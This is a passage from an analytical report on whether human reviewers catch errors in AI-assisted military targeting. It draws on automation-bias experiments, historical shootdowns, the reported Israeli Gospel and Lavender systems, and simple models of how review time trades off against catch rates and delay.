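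## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A forecast of 20 more wrong nominations is little help in predicting wrong strikes without an estimate of how many of the 20 a reviewer will catch. A few research teams have begun to study this with soldiers, or with civilians in simulated military tasks. Most of their experiments record whether people changed an answer or approved a strike, which is not the same as catching an error. Only one, at West Point, gives enough detail to estimate the share of errors a military group caught.

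### Cadets identifying aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then identified ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five of the ten, they could see enough of the aircraft to check it against the identification guide. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

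After most answers, the cadet received advice from an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They also varied whether the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still going through it. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

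Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as automation bias when the participant switched to the AI's wrong answer. On the easier pictures, cadets did this in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But the paper's statistical model predicts rates about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

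The two sets of figures differ because they are based on different trials. The 516 trials apparently include those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The model uses only the trials with wrong advice, which should be about half of the total. On that basis, the rates are 20 out of 258 (7.8 percent) and 143 out of 796 (18.0 percent), close to what the model predicts. The higher figures are more relevant to targeting because they measure how often wrong advice misled someone.

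On either count, the AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly. The civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

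The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. But the practice scores are a crude measure of skill because they come from only five pictures, and the groups differed in other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small course bonus. They also took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The experiment therefore shows that these cadets were harder to mislead than the civilians, but it does not establish that their training was the reason.

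### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, but the trial counts suggest that these figures do not measure aversion to AI advice. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If that conclusion holds, commanders should worry more about reviewers who block lawful strikes than about reviewers who approve unlawful ones.

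The task had only two possible answers, and the AI's advice was randomly right half the time, so it should have contradicted a cadet's first answer in about half of the trials, however skilled the cadet was. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with AI advice and about 262 contradictions. The paper describes an analysis of contradictions only, but that analysis includes 516 trials, nearly all of those with AI advice. The "aversion" figure therefore very probably includes cadets who had already answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed, and sensibly kept their answer.

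Such a measure would show algorithm aversion even in a cadet who has none. Suppose her initial answer is right 77 percent of the time and she always switches when correct advice contradicts her. The advice is correct in half of her trials, and in 77 percent of those she already has the right answer and nothing to change. The measure would count these trials, 38.5 percent of the total, as algorithm aversion.

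The published totals allow a rough reconstruction of what the cadets did, assuming that the AI gave correct advice in half of the 516 trials, that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, and that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with.

| First answer | AI advice correct (about 258 trials) | AI advice wrong (about 258 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 199 had nothing to change | 20 switched, 179 kept the right answer |
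| Wrong | 29 switched, 30 kept the wrong answer | 59 agreed with the AI's error |

On these assumptions, only about 30 of the 229 cases recorded as aversion were real refusals of correct advice. That is half of the 59 cases in which a cadet needed correcting, but this share is very uncertain. It falls to about a quarter if the cadets' first answers were 85 percent accurate, and rises above 60 percent if they were 70 percent accurate. The experiment may well have found some aversion, but the 44 percent figure should not be used as the rate of aversion.

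By the same reconstruction, the cadets ended up rejecting 179 of 258 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 69 percent, and 30 of 258 correct ones, a false veto rate of 12 percent. The catch rate would be 62 percent if their first answers were 70 percent accurate, and 77 percent if they were 85 percent accurate. The cadets had real but incomplete control over the result, and they worked in helpful conditions, with a clear picture, a guide to check it against, and no attack under way.

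In about 59 of the 79 misses, the cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine before seeing any advice, so most of the misses did not come from deferring to it. A reviewer who never defers to the software will still approve a water tanker as a launcher if it looks like a launcher to her too. A sharper image or a second source might help in those cases, but warning her not to trust the software would not.

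### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

The civilians came from a larger study of about 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Across all nine countries, people changed their answer in 23 percent of the trials in which they received advice. They did so slightly more often when the picture was harder, and less often when they had done well on the practice pictures. After AI advice, 18 percent of those who got every practice picture right switched, compared with over 25 percent of those who got none right.

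Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI had the highest predicted chance of switching after AI advice, at 25 percent. The figure was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They interpret this to mean that beginners are wary of AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and only the most experienced rely on it about as much as they should.

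But someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so a fall in switching from 25 to 16 percent could mean fewer mistakes or more stubbornness. The paper reports that, among people who had done poorly in practice and whose first answer was wrong, those with more AI background were better at accepting a correction from the algorithm. Their accuracy rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This supports the view that experience helps, but people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

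### Reversals in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. Each participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

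The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of disagreements. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 percent. They changed their decision on whether to fire about as often.

In the laboratory, accuracy accordingly fell from 72.1 percent for participants' first answers to 53.8 percent for their final answers after the robot disagreed. In the online experiment, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. A lifelike humanoid swayed people only slightly more than a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box (67.9 against 65.1 percent), so replacing a conversational assistant with a plain display would probably not remove the problem.

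Participants were not told that the robot was guessing, and following it made sense if they believed it was right 90 percent of the time. They also could not easily have found out. A robot with 90 percent accuracy would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about 4 of the 12 trials instead of 6, and nobody can reliably detect that difference in so short a session. The experiment shows that people may trust a machine heavily before they know anything about its accuracy, even after it has told them that it is fallible and that the decision is theirs. Officials describe Maven in much the same way, as a fallible system that leaves the decision to people.

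When the robot agreed with people, it also raised their confidence by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement carried no information. In the laboratory, people who reversed their answers were no more confident afterwards than before. A reviewer can therefore sign an approval while still having serious doubts.

Holbrook and colleagues recorded far more switching than the West Point experiment did. On the reconstruction above, only about one in ten cadets who began with the right answer gave it up when the AI contradicted them. Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed in how much evidence people could check, which matters for targeting. The cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide, while participants in the drone simulation had only a fading memory of a symbol. This fits the critics' argument that time alone is not enough,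 since the drone participants had unlimited time but nothing to check. A direct test would give the same reviewers the same wrong advice with and without the underlying evidence.

### What officers say and what they approve

Two studies of military personnel suggest that aversion to AI may be common too. The larger is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

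*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have so often repeated the claim that humans rubber-stamp AI targets that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

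The challenge is fair, and this is the most realistic experiment so far, but comparing approval rates cannot show whether reviewers catch errors. If reviewers approved 80 percent of officers' nominations and 70 percent of the software's, whether or not the targets were lawful, they would show aversion to the software but catch errors no better than chance. The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. It helped if it made people more willing to approve correct nominations, but if it also made them more willing to approve wrong ones, it removed a useful hesitation.

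*Black Box Warfare* therefore weakens the claim that soldiers defer to AI more than to people. It does not settle whether they defer too much to both. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

In the smaller study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said that they had blindly followed it, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and few would admit to blind obedience.

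Together with the drone simulation, these results suggest that people may trust software to recognise things but distrust it to judge whether to kill. No experiment has directly compared these two kinds of trust. If the pattern is real, an analyst could accept a wrong label at the detection step of the targeting cycle, and the commander would then have less reason to be wary of it because it would arrive in a file that human staff had prepared.

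To study what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, ran a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Officers judged hypothetical options whose features varied at random, which allowed him to estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. But an officer who gives sensible answers about which systems she would trust may still miss a wrong target nomination in practice. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko also notes that too little trust can slow target approval.

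### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. Aegis tracked the plane and supplied its altitude, speed and transponder signal, but the crew had to determine what type of aircraft it was. The ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a transponder code of the kind civil aircraft use. Crew members instead reported a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and said the plane was descending towards the ship.

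Investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left. They also concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read their data. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The captain was relying on what his crew told him. The large displays did not show altitude, so anyone checking whether the plane was climbing had to read changing numbers on a smaller screen.

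The crew therefore acted against correct data, but there was no correct machine verdict for them to overrule. An algorithm that labelled the plane a probable airliner might have saved it, or the crew might have dismissed the label, just as they misread the altitude. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. That suggests the available information was good enough for a correct decision, at least on a ship that was not in a gun battle.

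### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake twice. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers fired to protect themselves.

The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, so a friendly aircraft on an ordinary approach could meet them. The battery got no valid reply when it queried the Tornado's transponder, and it lacked the communication links that would have shown it more of the air traffic. Its crew had trained to recognise generic threats and react quickly, but had little practice at spotting false alarms.

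On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By later accounts, the crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. The second case was therefore partly a failure to supervise a weapon that could fire without approval, whereas in the first the soldiers accepted a wrong classification and decided to shoot.

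A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had been taught to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed a culture of fast reaction and uncritical trust, and crews who did not know the system well enough to doubt it. The soldiers' automation bias was partly a result of how their organisation had trained them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on individuals do not measure this kind of error.

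Telling crews to trust their equipment more might have helped on the Vincennes but would have made the Patriot errors more likely, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effects. Both crews needed a quick way to see the information that distinguished a threat from a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The Vincennes crew needed to see the trend in altitude, and the Patriot crew needed to see the wider air picture.

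### Remedies with some evidence

One common proposal is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which "cognitive forcing", meaning design that makes people think before they accept advice, reduced overtrust. The military experiments have not tested this proposal. All participants in the West Point, nine-country and drone studies answered before they received advice, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first.

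Participants in the drone simulation also gave way in most disagreements even after committing to an answer, so committing first is not enough. Independent judgement probably helps most when reviewers have their own evidence to return to. Judging first is still useful because it leaves a record. If analysts label a picture before the software's label appears, a command can later count how often each was right. Maven's analysts validate labels that the model has already drawn. Reversing the order for every detection would use up much of the time the software saves, but a command could do it for a random sample.

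Another possible remedy is to give reviewers honest information about a system's reliability. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the untested one. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in ordinary life, but the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a false claim would presumably have persuaded them just as well. The remedy therefore depends on a force measuring error rates and reporting them truthfully. The best evidence that reliability cues improve decisions comes from the trial with physicians and ChatGPT.

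The case for training rests mainly on the cadets, and it is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive AI training, and in the model that compares them with civilians, a person's AI background had no detectable effect on automation bias. The West Point group did differ from the civilians, but motivation, aptitude or general military education could explain the difference. To test training, an academy could teach half of a class about a model's known errors in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and compare how many errors each half catches in between. The content of the training matters because training can also teach people to trust a system too much, as it did with the Patriot crews.

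Explanations of the software's output have the least evidence behind them as a way to catch errors. They made Israeli personnel as willing to act on software as on human intelligence, which is useful only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check an output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

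### Conditions no experiment has reproduced

No published experiment has measured how many wrong nominations officers catch over many hours in combat. In the experiments with cadets and members of the public, sessions lasted a few minutes. The Israeli experiments used military personnel and a realistic interface, but the strikes were hypothetical. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, as the aversion to strikes with high collateral damage suggests, or more inclined to believe what they already expect, as happened on the Vincennes.

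The error rates were also unrealistic. Half of the advice in the aircraft studies was wrong, while a system that armed forces considered ready for use would presumably err much less often. A reviewer who sees ten nominations an hour, 2 percent of them wrong, would meet one wrong nomination every five hours on average. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets caught about 69 percent of the errors, but they might therefore catch a smaller share late in a long shift with more accurate software.

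The experiments also did not test whether people notice what software fails to flag. Participants in the aircraft studies always received a picture and a question, so they never had to notice an aircraft that the system had missed. Kahn and colleagues list such errors of omission as something their design could not measure. Participants worked alone rather than in a team, where an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander might catch each other's mistakes or each assume that someone else had checked.

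An armed force could partly measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing nominations it knows to be wrong into the normal queue during exercises. It would need many of them to get a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If they caught 120 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent. At a realistic error rate of 2 percent, a queue with 200 wrong nominations would contain 10,000 in total, so the exercise would have to involve many reviewers or last for weeks.

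## What the pace of AI-assisted targeting leaves for review

The number of wrong nominations reviewers catch depends partly on how long they can spend on each one. AI affects this time because armed forces that use it produce nominations faster and need fewer people to process them.

### Staff and speed in the US military

The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many people consider the most efficient in US military history.

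The comparison comes from exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The brief leaves out operational details because the army still uses the system, so outsiders can't check whether the small cell was as accurate as the large one. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. But when the soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they also worked with its developers to improve it.

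Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly and did no other work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to check each target, each would have 36 seconds to do so.

CSIS states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times as many as was possible before. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because many people worked in parallel and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began.

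Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staff plan and approve targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for that process. The same legal rules apply to both, but in dynamic targeting a commander often has to decide with incomplete information and no time to gather more. Staff may study a missile base for months before a war but have only a few minutes to assess a launcher that leaves its shelter on the first morning. CSIS does not say how many of the 1,000 targets were of each kind, so some could have been reviewed very thoroughly and others very hurriedly. Information gathered well in advance can also go out of date, as may have happened at Minab.

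### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public accounts of hurried review concern Gaza, though they rely heavily on anonymous testimony that the Israeli military disputes. Israel's Gospel system produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and a human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), the recommended targets include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israeli forces reportedly attack to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

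Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that it had previously found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 war, he said, its targeting division used the system to produce 100 a day, and Israeli forces attacked half of them. After October 2023, the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds more targets, allowing the bombing to continue without a pause, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished.

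The Lavender system scores people instead of buildings. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Fortune (2024) summarises their account, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names. According to Human Rights Watch, officers set the score above which a person could become a target.

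Human Rights Watch also found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organization thinks the tool was either Lavender or one with the same underlying technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, which starts with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm looks for what they have in common in the surveillance data, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Possible signs include being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people in a war zone may do for innocent reasons.

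This method makes errors hard to measure, because the "unlabeled" group mixes civilians with militants the army has not yet identified. Someone has to investigate a sample of the people the system flags to find out how many are militants. Mistakes in the starting group also lead to mistakes in whom the system flags. Fortune reports that the data included some civil defence workers, which could lead the system to give high scores to other rescue workers.

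Location tracking also affected what a reviewer knew about a strike. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool that works like the "Where's Daddy?" system, which, according to media reports, often tracks people to their family homes. Human Rights Watch warns that phone location data is not accurate enough for precise strikes, and that people in a war often change phones. If 90 percent of the names and 90 percent of the phone locations were right, and the errors were independent, only 81 percent of strikes would hit the right person in the right place.

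The other tool estimated how many civilians remained in each of 620 sections of Gaza, mainly by tracking more than a million mobile phones. Officers told journalists that it influenced where they could attack and with what weapons. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and many residents could not charge their phones. A crowded area could therefore have looked empty, and a commander could have approved a large bomb there based on a false estimate.

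### The reported checks and the Israeli denial

Abraham's sources said that the army approved Lavender for general use after a check on a sample of its list found 90 percent accuracy. According to an extract on Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One officer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, mainly checking that the target was a man.

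The sources also described limits on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. According to The Guardian, which received the testimony from +972 and Local Call, one officer put the limit for a strike on a junior militant at 15 during the war's opening week and said that at another time it was only five. A second officer recalled a limit of up to 20. For the most senior Hamas officials, the reported limit was over 100.

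In its reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. According to the reply, IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and the IDF assesses expected civilian harm for each strike, not by category. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

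Fortune could not verify the officers' account. The denial and the testimony could both be true on some points, since a directive may require an independent check that some units reduce to a glance. Procedures are also believed to have differed between sectors and commanders, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The denial of prediction is harder to accept, because Unit 8200's head of AI had described a tool that does something very similar. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where Israel used these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

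Kahn and colleagues dispute the 20-second account in a footnote, where they call reports of humans having only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and cite Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024). In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The footnote does not give the evidence against the officers' testimony, and Kahn and colleagues treat the wider controversy as outside their paper's scope.

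Their explanation also fits very short checks. If commanders had already accepted that one name in ten could be wrong, they had little reason to make analysts spend longer on each. The important human decision would then have been where to set the score, and it would have made little difference whether the later check took 20 seconds or two minutes. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine attributed the scale of the killing to deliberate human decisions. The 20-second figure is best treated as testimony about how some officers worked, not as an established average for the whole army.

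### The hours needed to check 37,000 names

Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A team of 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish the quick checks in about two hours and the longer ones in a little over 12 days. The longer checks would have been a serious burden in wartime, but a large intelligence service could have managed them.

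The officer's own workload suggests the same. If "dozens" means 60 names a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total, while an eight-hour day would have allowed eight minutes for each name. He presumably had other work, but the number of names alone does not explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each.

If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The true number could be higher or lower, because the 10 percent was estimated from a sample and depends on whom the military counted as a militant. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel defines terrorist groups broadly and has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. A person could therefore fit the system's definition of a militant and still be a civilian under the law of war.

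If the 20-second check caught 10 percent of the wrong names, mostly women, and a 20-minute check would have caught 60 percent, the longer check would have removed another 1,850 people from the list. This would have taken about six and a half extra hours of work per person removed. These catch rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones. But even if the true gain were a tenth as large, catching each additional error would take less than two weeks of one analyst's time.

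### What a review is worth

Longer reviews are not always better, because they delay lawful strikes, and reviewers reject some correct nominations however long they take. The threshold rule for bank payments compared the harm of acting wrongly, H, with the benefit of acting rightly, B. The same quantities give the value of reviewing a nomination instead of approving it unread:

V = q·s·H − (1 − q)·f·B − c

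Here q is the share of nominations that are wrong, s is the catch rate, f is the false veto rate, and c is the loss caused by the delay. The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents by catching wrong nominations. The second is the benefit lost when she rejects correct ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong (q = 10 percent). Reviewers catch 30 of these (s = 30 percent) and approve the other 70. They also reject 45 of the 900 correct nominations (f = 5 percent). Of the 925 targets they approve, 7.6 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent before review. Leaving delay aside, the review is worthwhile if one wrong strike is worse than the loss of 1.5 lawful ones.

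To see the effect of time, suppose a wrong strike does five times as much harm as a right one does good, and the catch rate falls as reviewers hurry while the false veto rate stays at 5 percent. Also suppose each minute of review loses 0.005B for a building that will still be there tomorrow, but 0.02B for a launcher about to move. The last two columns show the value of reviewing all 1,000 nominations, measured in right strikes.

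| Time per nomination | Catch rate | Wrong nominations approved | Value of review: building | Value of review: launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 70% | 30 | 205 | −95 |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 50 | 180 | 105 |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 70 | 95 | 65 |
| 20 seconds | 5% | 95 | −22 | −27 |

The longest of the four reviews is best for the building. Five minutes is best for the launcher, because the extra errors caught in a 20-minute review don't make up for the added delay. At 20 seconds, the reviewer rejects right and wrong nominations at the same rate, so she blocks 45 lawful strikes along with five wrong ones. On these figures, the 20-second review is worse than no review, even without counting the false assurance it gives.

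When reviewers have less time, how many more errors they miss depends on the task. The West Point cadets probably caught about two-thirds of the errors in 7 or 10 seconds because they had the aircraft and a guide in front of them. Deciding from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group could take hours, and a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on his file may learn little beyond his sex.

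Delay also does more harm when nominations arrive faster than people can review them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle 12 an hour. If 15 arrive every hour, 24 will be waiting after eight hours, and the last of them will wait two hours. If her superiors tell her to hurry instead, her catch rate will fall, as the lower rows of the table show.

### When the list itself is the problem

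The formula compares review only with approving every nomination, so it can give review a high value even when making no strikes would be better. If a wrong strike does 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, reviewing 1,000 nominations with the 30 percent catch rate is worth 405 right strikes, before subtracting any harm from delay. But 855 right strikes and 70 wrong ones would still follow, and the wrong ones would do as much harm as 1,050 right strikes do good. The commander would do better to make no strikes from this list until someone improves the list or the review.

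One of the officers defended Lavender to +972 and Local Call by saying that a junior militant was not worth much manpower and time, so it was acceptable to live with the system's margin of error. Under the threshold rule, however, a less valuable target requires more certainty. If a wrong strike is five times as bad as killing a senior commander is good, the attacker should be at least 83 percent sure of the target. If killing a junior militant brings only a fifth of that benefit, the required certainty rises to 96 percent. A list that is 90 percent accurate would meet the first standard but not the second. An attacker who has too little time to check a minor target therefore has a reason to leave him off the list rather than attack him with less evidence.

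Checking names also does not prevent the deaths that the reported limits allowed. If the rules permit a strike expected to kill 15 civilians along with one junior militant, a reviewer who catches every misidentified target could still approve it. To prevent those deaths, someone would have to review the limit or the estimate of who is in the building.

### Whether speed frees time for hard cases

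Defenders of AI in targeting reply that software gives people more time for judgement by removing routine work, and there is a lot of it to remove. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The IDF told the Washington Post, according to Ynetnews, that its tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and it is possible for software to do both.

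Drew Cukor said that work before Maven was 97 percent gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software removed all the gathering and the same staff handled ten times as many targets, each target would get more than three times as much analysis as before. But if a hundredth of the staff handled the same number of targets, as in the 18th Airborne's comparison, each would get only a third as much. Analysis per target would stay the same if each person handled about 33 times as many targets. Cukor was speaking loosely, and software does not remove all the gathering, so the real break-even point is probably lower.

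Speed could therefore improve review or weaken it, depending on how a force uses the time it saves. Under Kurilla's test, a force is more efficient if it handles more targets with fewer people. A commander who wanted better review would have to reserve some of the saved time for it, for instance by capping the number of nominations each person handles in a day.

A force could also divide the time unevenly. Two minutes for each of 1,000 nominations adds up to about 33 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend 11 minutes on each of the 100 cases that software picks out as hardest and one minute on each of the other 900. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the long reviews and 15 percent in the short ones. The number they catch then depends on how well the software picks. If 80 of the wrong nominations are among the hard cases,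 reviewers catch 51, compared with 30 when every case gets two minutes. If the software picks no better than chance, only 10 are among them, and reviewers catch about 20.

This kind of sorting becomes more useful as the software improves. If only 1 percent of nominations were wrong, the original reviewers would catch 3 of the 10 errors in 1,000 nominations and block about 50 lawful strikes. Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong would avoid blocking many of those strikes. But if the system gives a wrong target a confident score, that target will be among the cases that get the least attention.

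### Records that would answer the question

Armed forces could find out whether faster targeting gives reviewers more time by recording how long each reviewer has a file open, what they look at and what they decide. This should be possible in Maven, which already carries a target from the analyst to the commander and the firing unit and can store the damage assessments that follow. An open file does not prove that anyone was reading it, but the time it was open sets an upper limit on how long the review took.

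A force should compare review times on its busiest and quietest days to see whether software frees time for hard cases. If it does, each nomination near homes, schools and hospitals should get as much review time when the total number of nominations doubles. If that review time halves, the force is using the saved time for more strikes. Rejection rates would also help, but only alongside an independent estimate of how many nominations were wrong.

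A separate team could get that estimate by re-examining a random sample of approved and rejected nominations without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. This would give approximate values for q, s and f, and comparing them across different review times would replace the guesses in the table with evidence. The force would have to keep records of the nominations it rejects. After the 2021 Gaza war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Without those records, the system could not be trained on reviewers' corrections, and nobody could count the errors reviewers had caught.

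## What changes about override when a wrong decision kills

With better records, an armed force could learn how often its reviewers approve wrong targets, but only after the strikes. A bank that reviews card payments can undo most of its errors, hears about them from cardholders and can measure the losses in money, but little of this is possible when an armed force strikes a wrong target.

### Errors that nobody can undo

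A bank needs less certainty before it acts if it can undo its errors. In the earlier example, wrongly blocking a purchase cost 5 and stopping a fraud saved 100, so the bank needed to be only 4.8 percent sure of fraud to block a purchase. If the block were permanent and cost the customer 100, the bank would need to be 50 percent sure.

After a wrong strike, an armed force can help the survivors, compensate families and cancel a second attack, but it cannot reverse the deaths. It therefore has to catch errors before the weapon lands, whereas a bank can correct them later through appeals and refunds. If the harm of a wrong strike (H) is ten times the harm of missing a right one (B), the threshold rule, p > H/(H + B), requires the probability that the strike is right (p) to exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent.

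A decision not to strike is often reversible, though, since a commander who spares a truck today may be able to attack it tomorrow. The threshold rule leaves this out because it compares striking only with doing nothing. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the truck by the shed is a launcher. Striking now is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45 of a right strike. The commander could instead wait for a drone pass that will show whether the truck is a launcher, with a one-in-five risk that a real launcher leaves first. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76.

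She should therefore wait, even though 95 percent is above the threshold. Striking at once is better only if she is more than 98 percent sure. A less reliable drone pass, or a launcher about to fire, would favour striking sooner.

### Errors that nobody discovers

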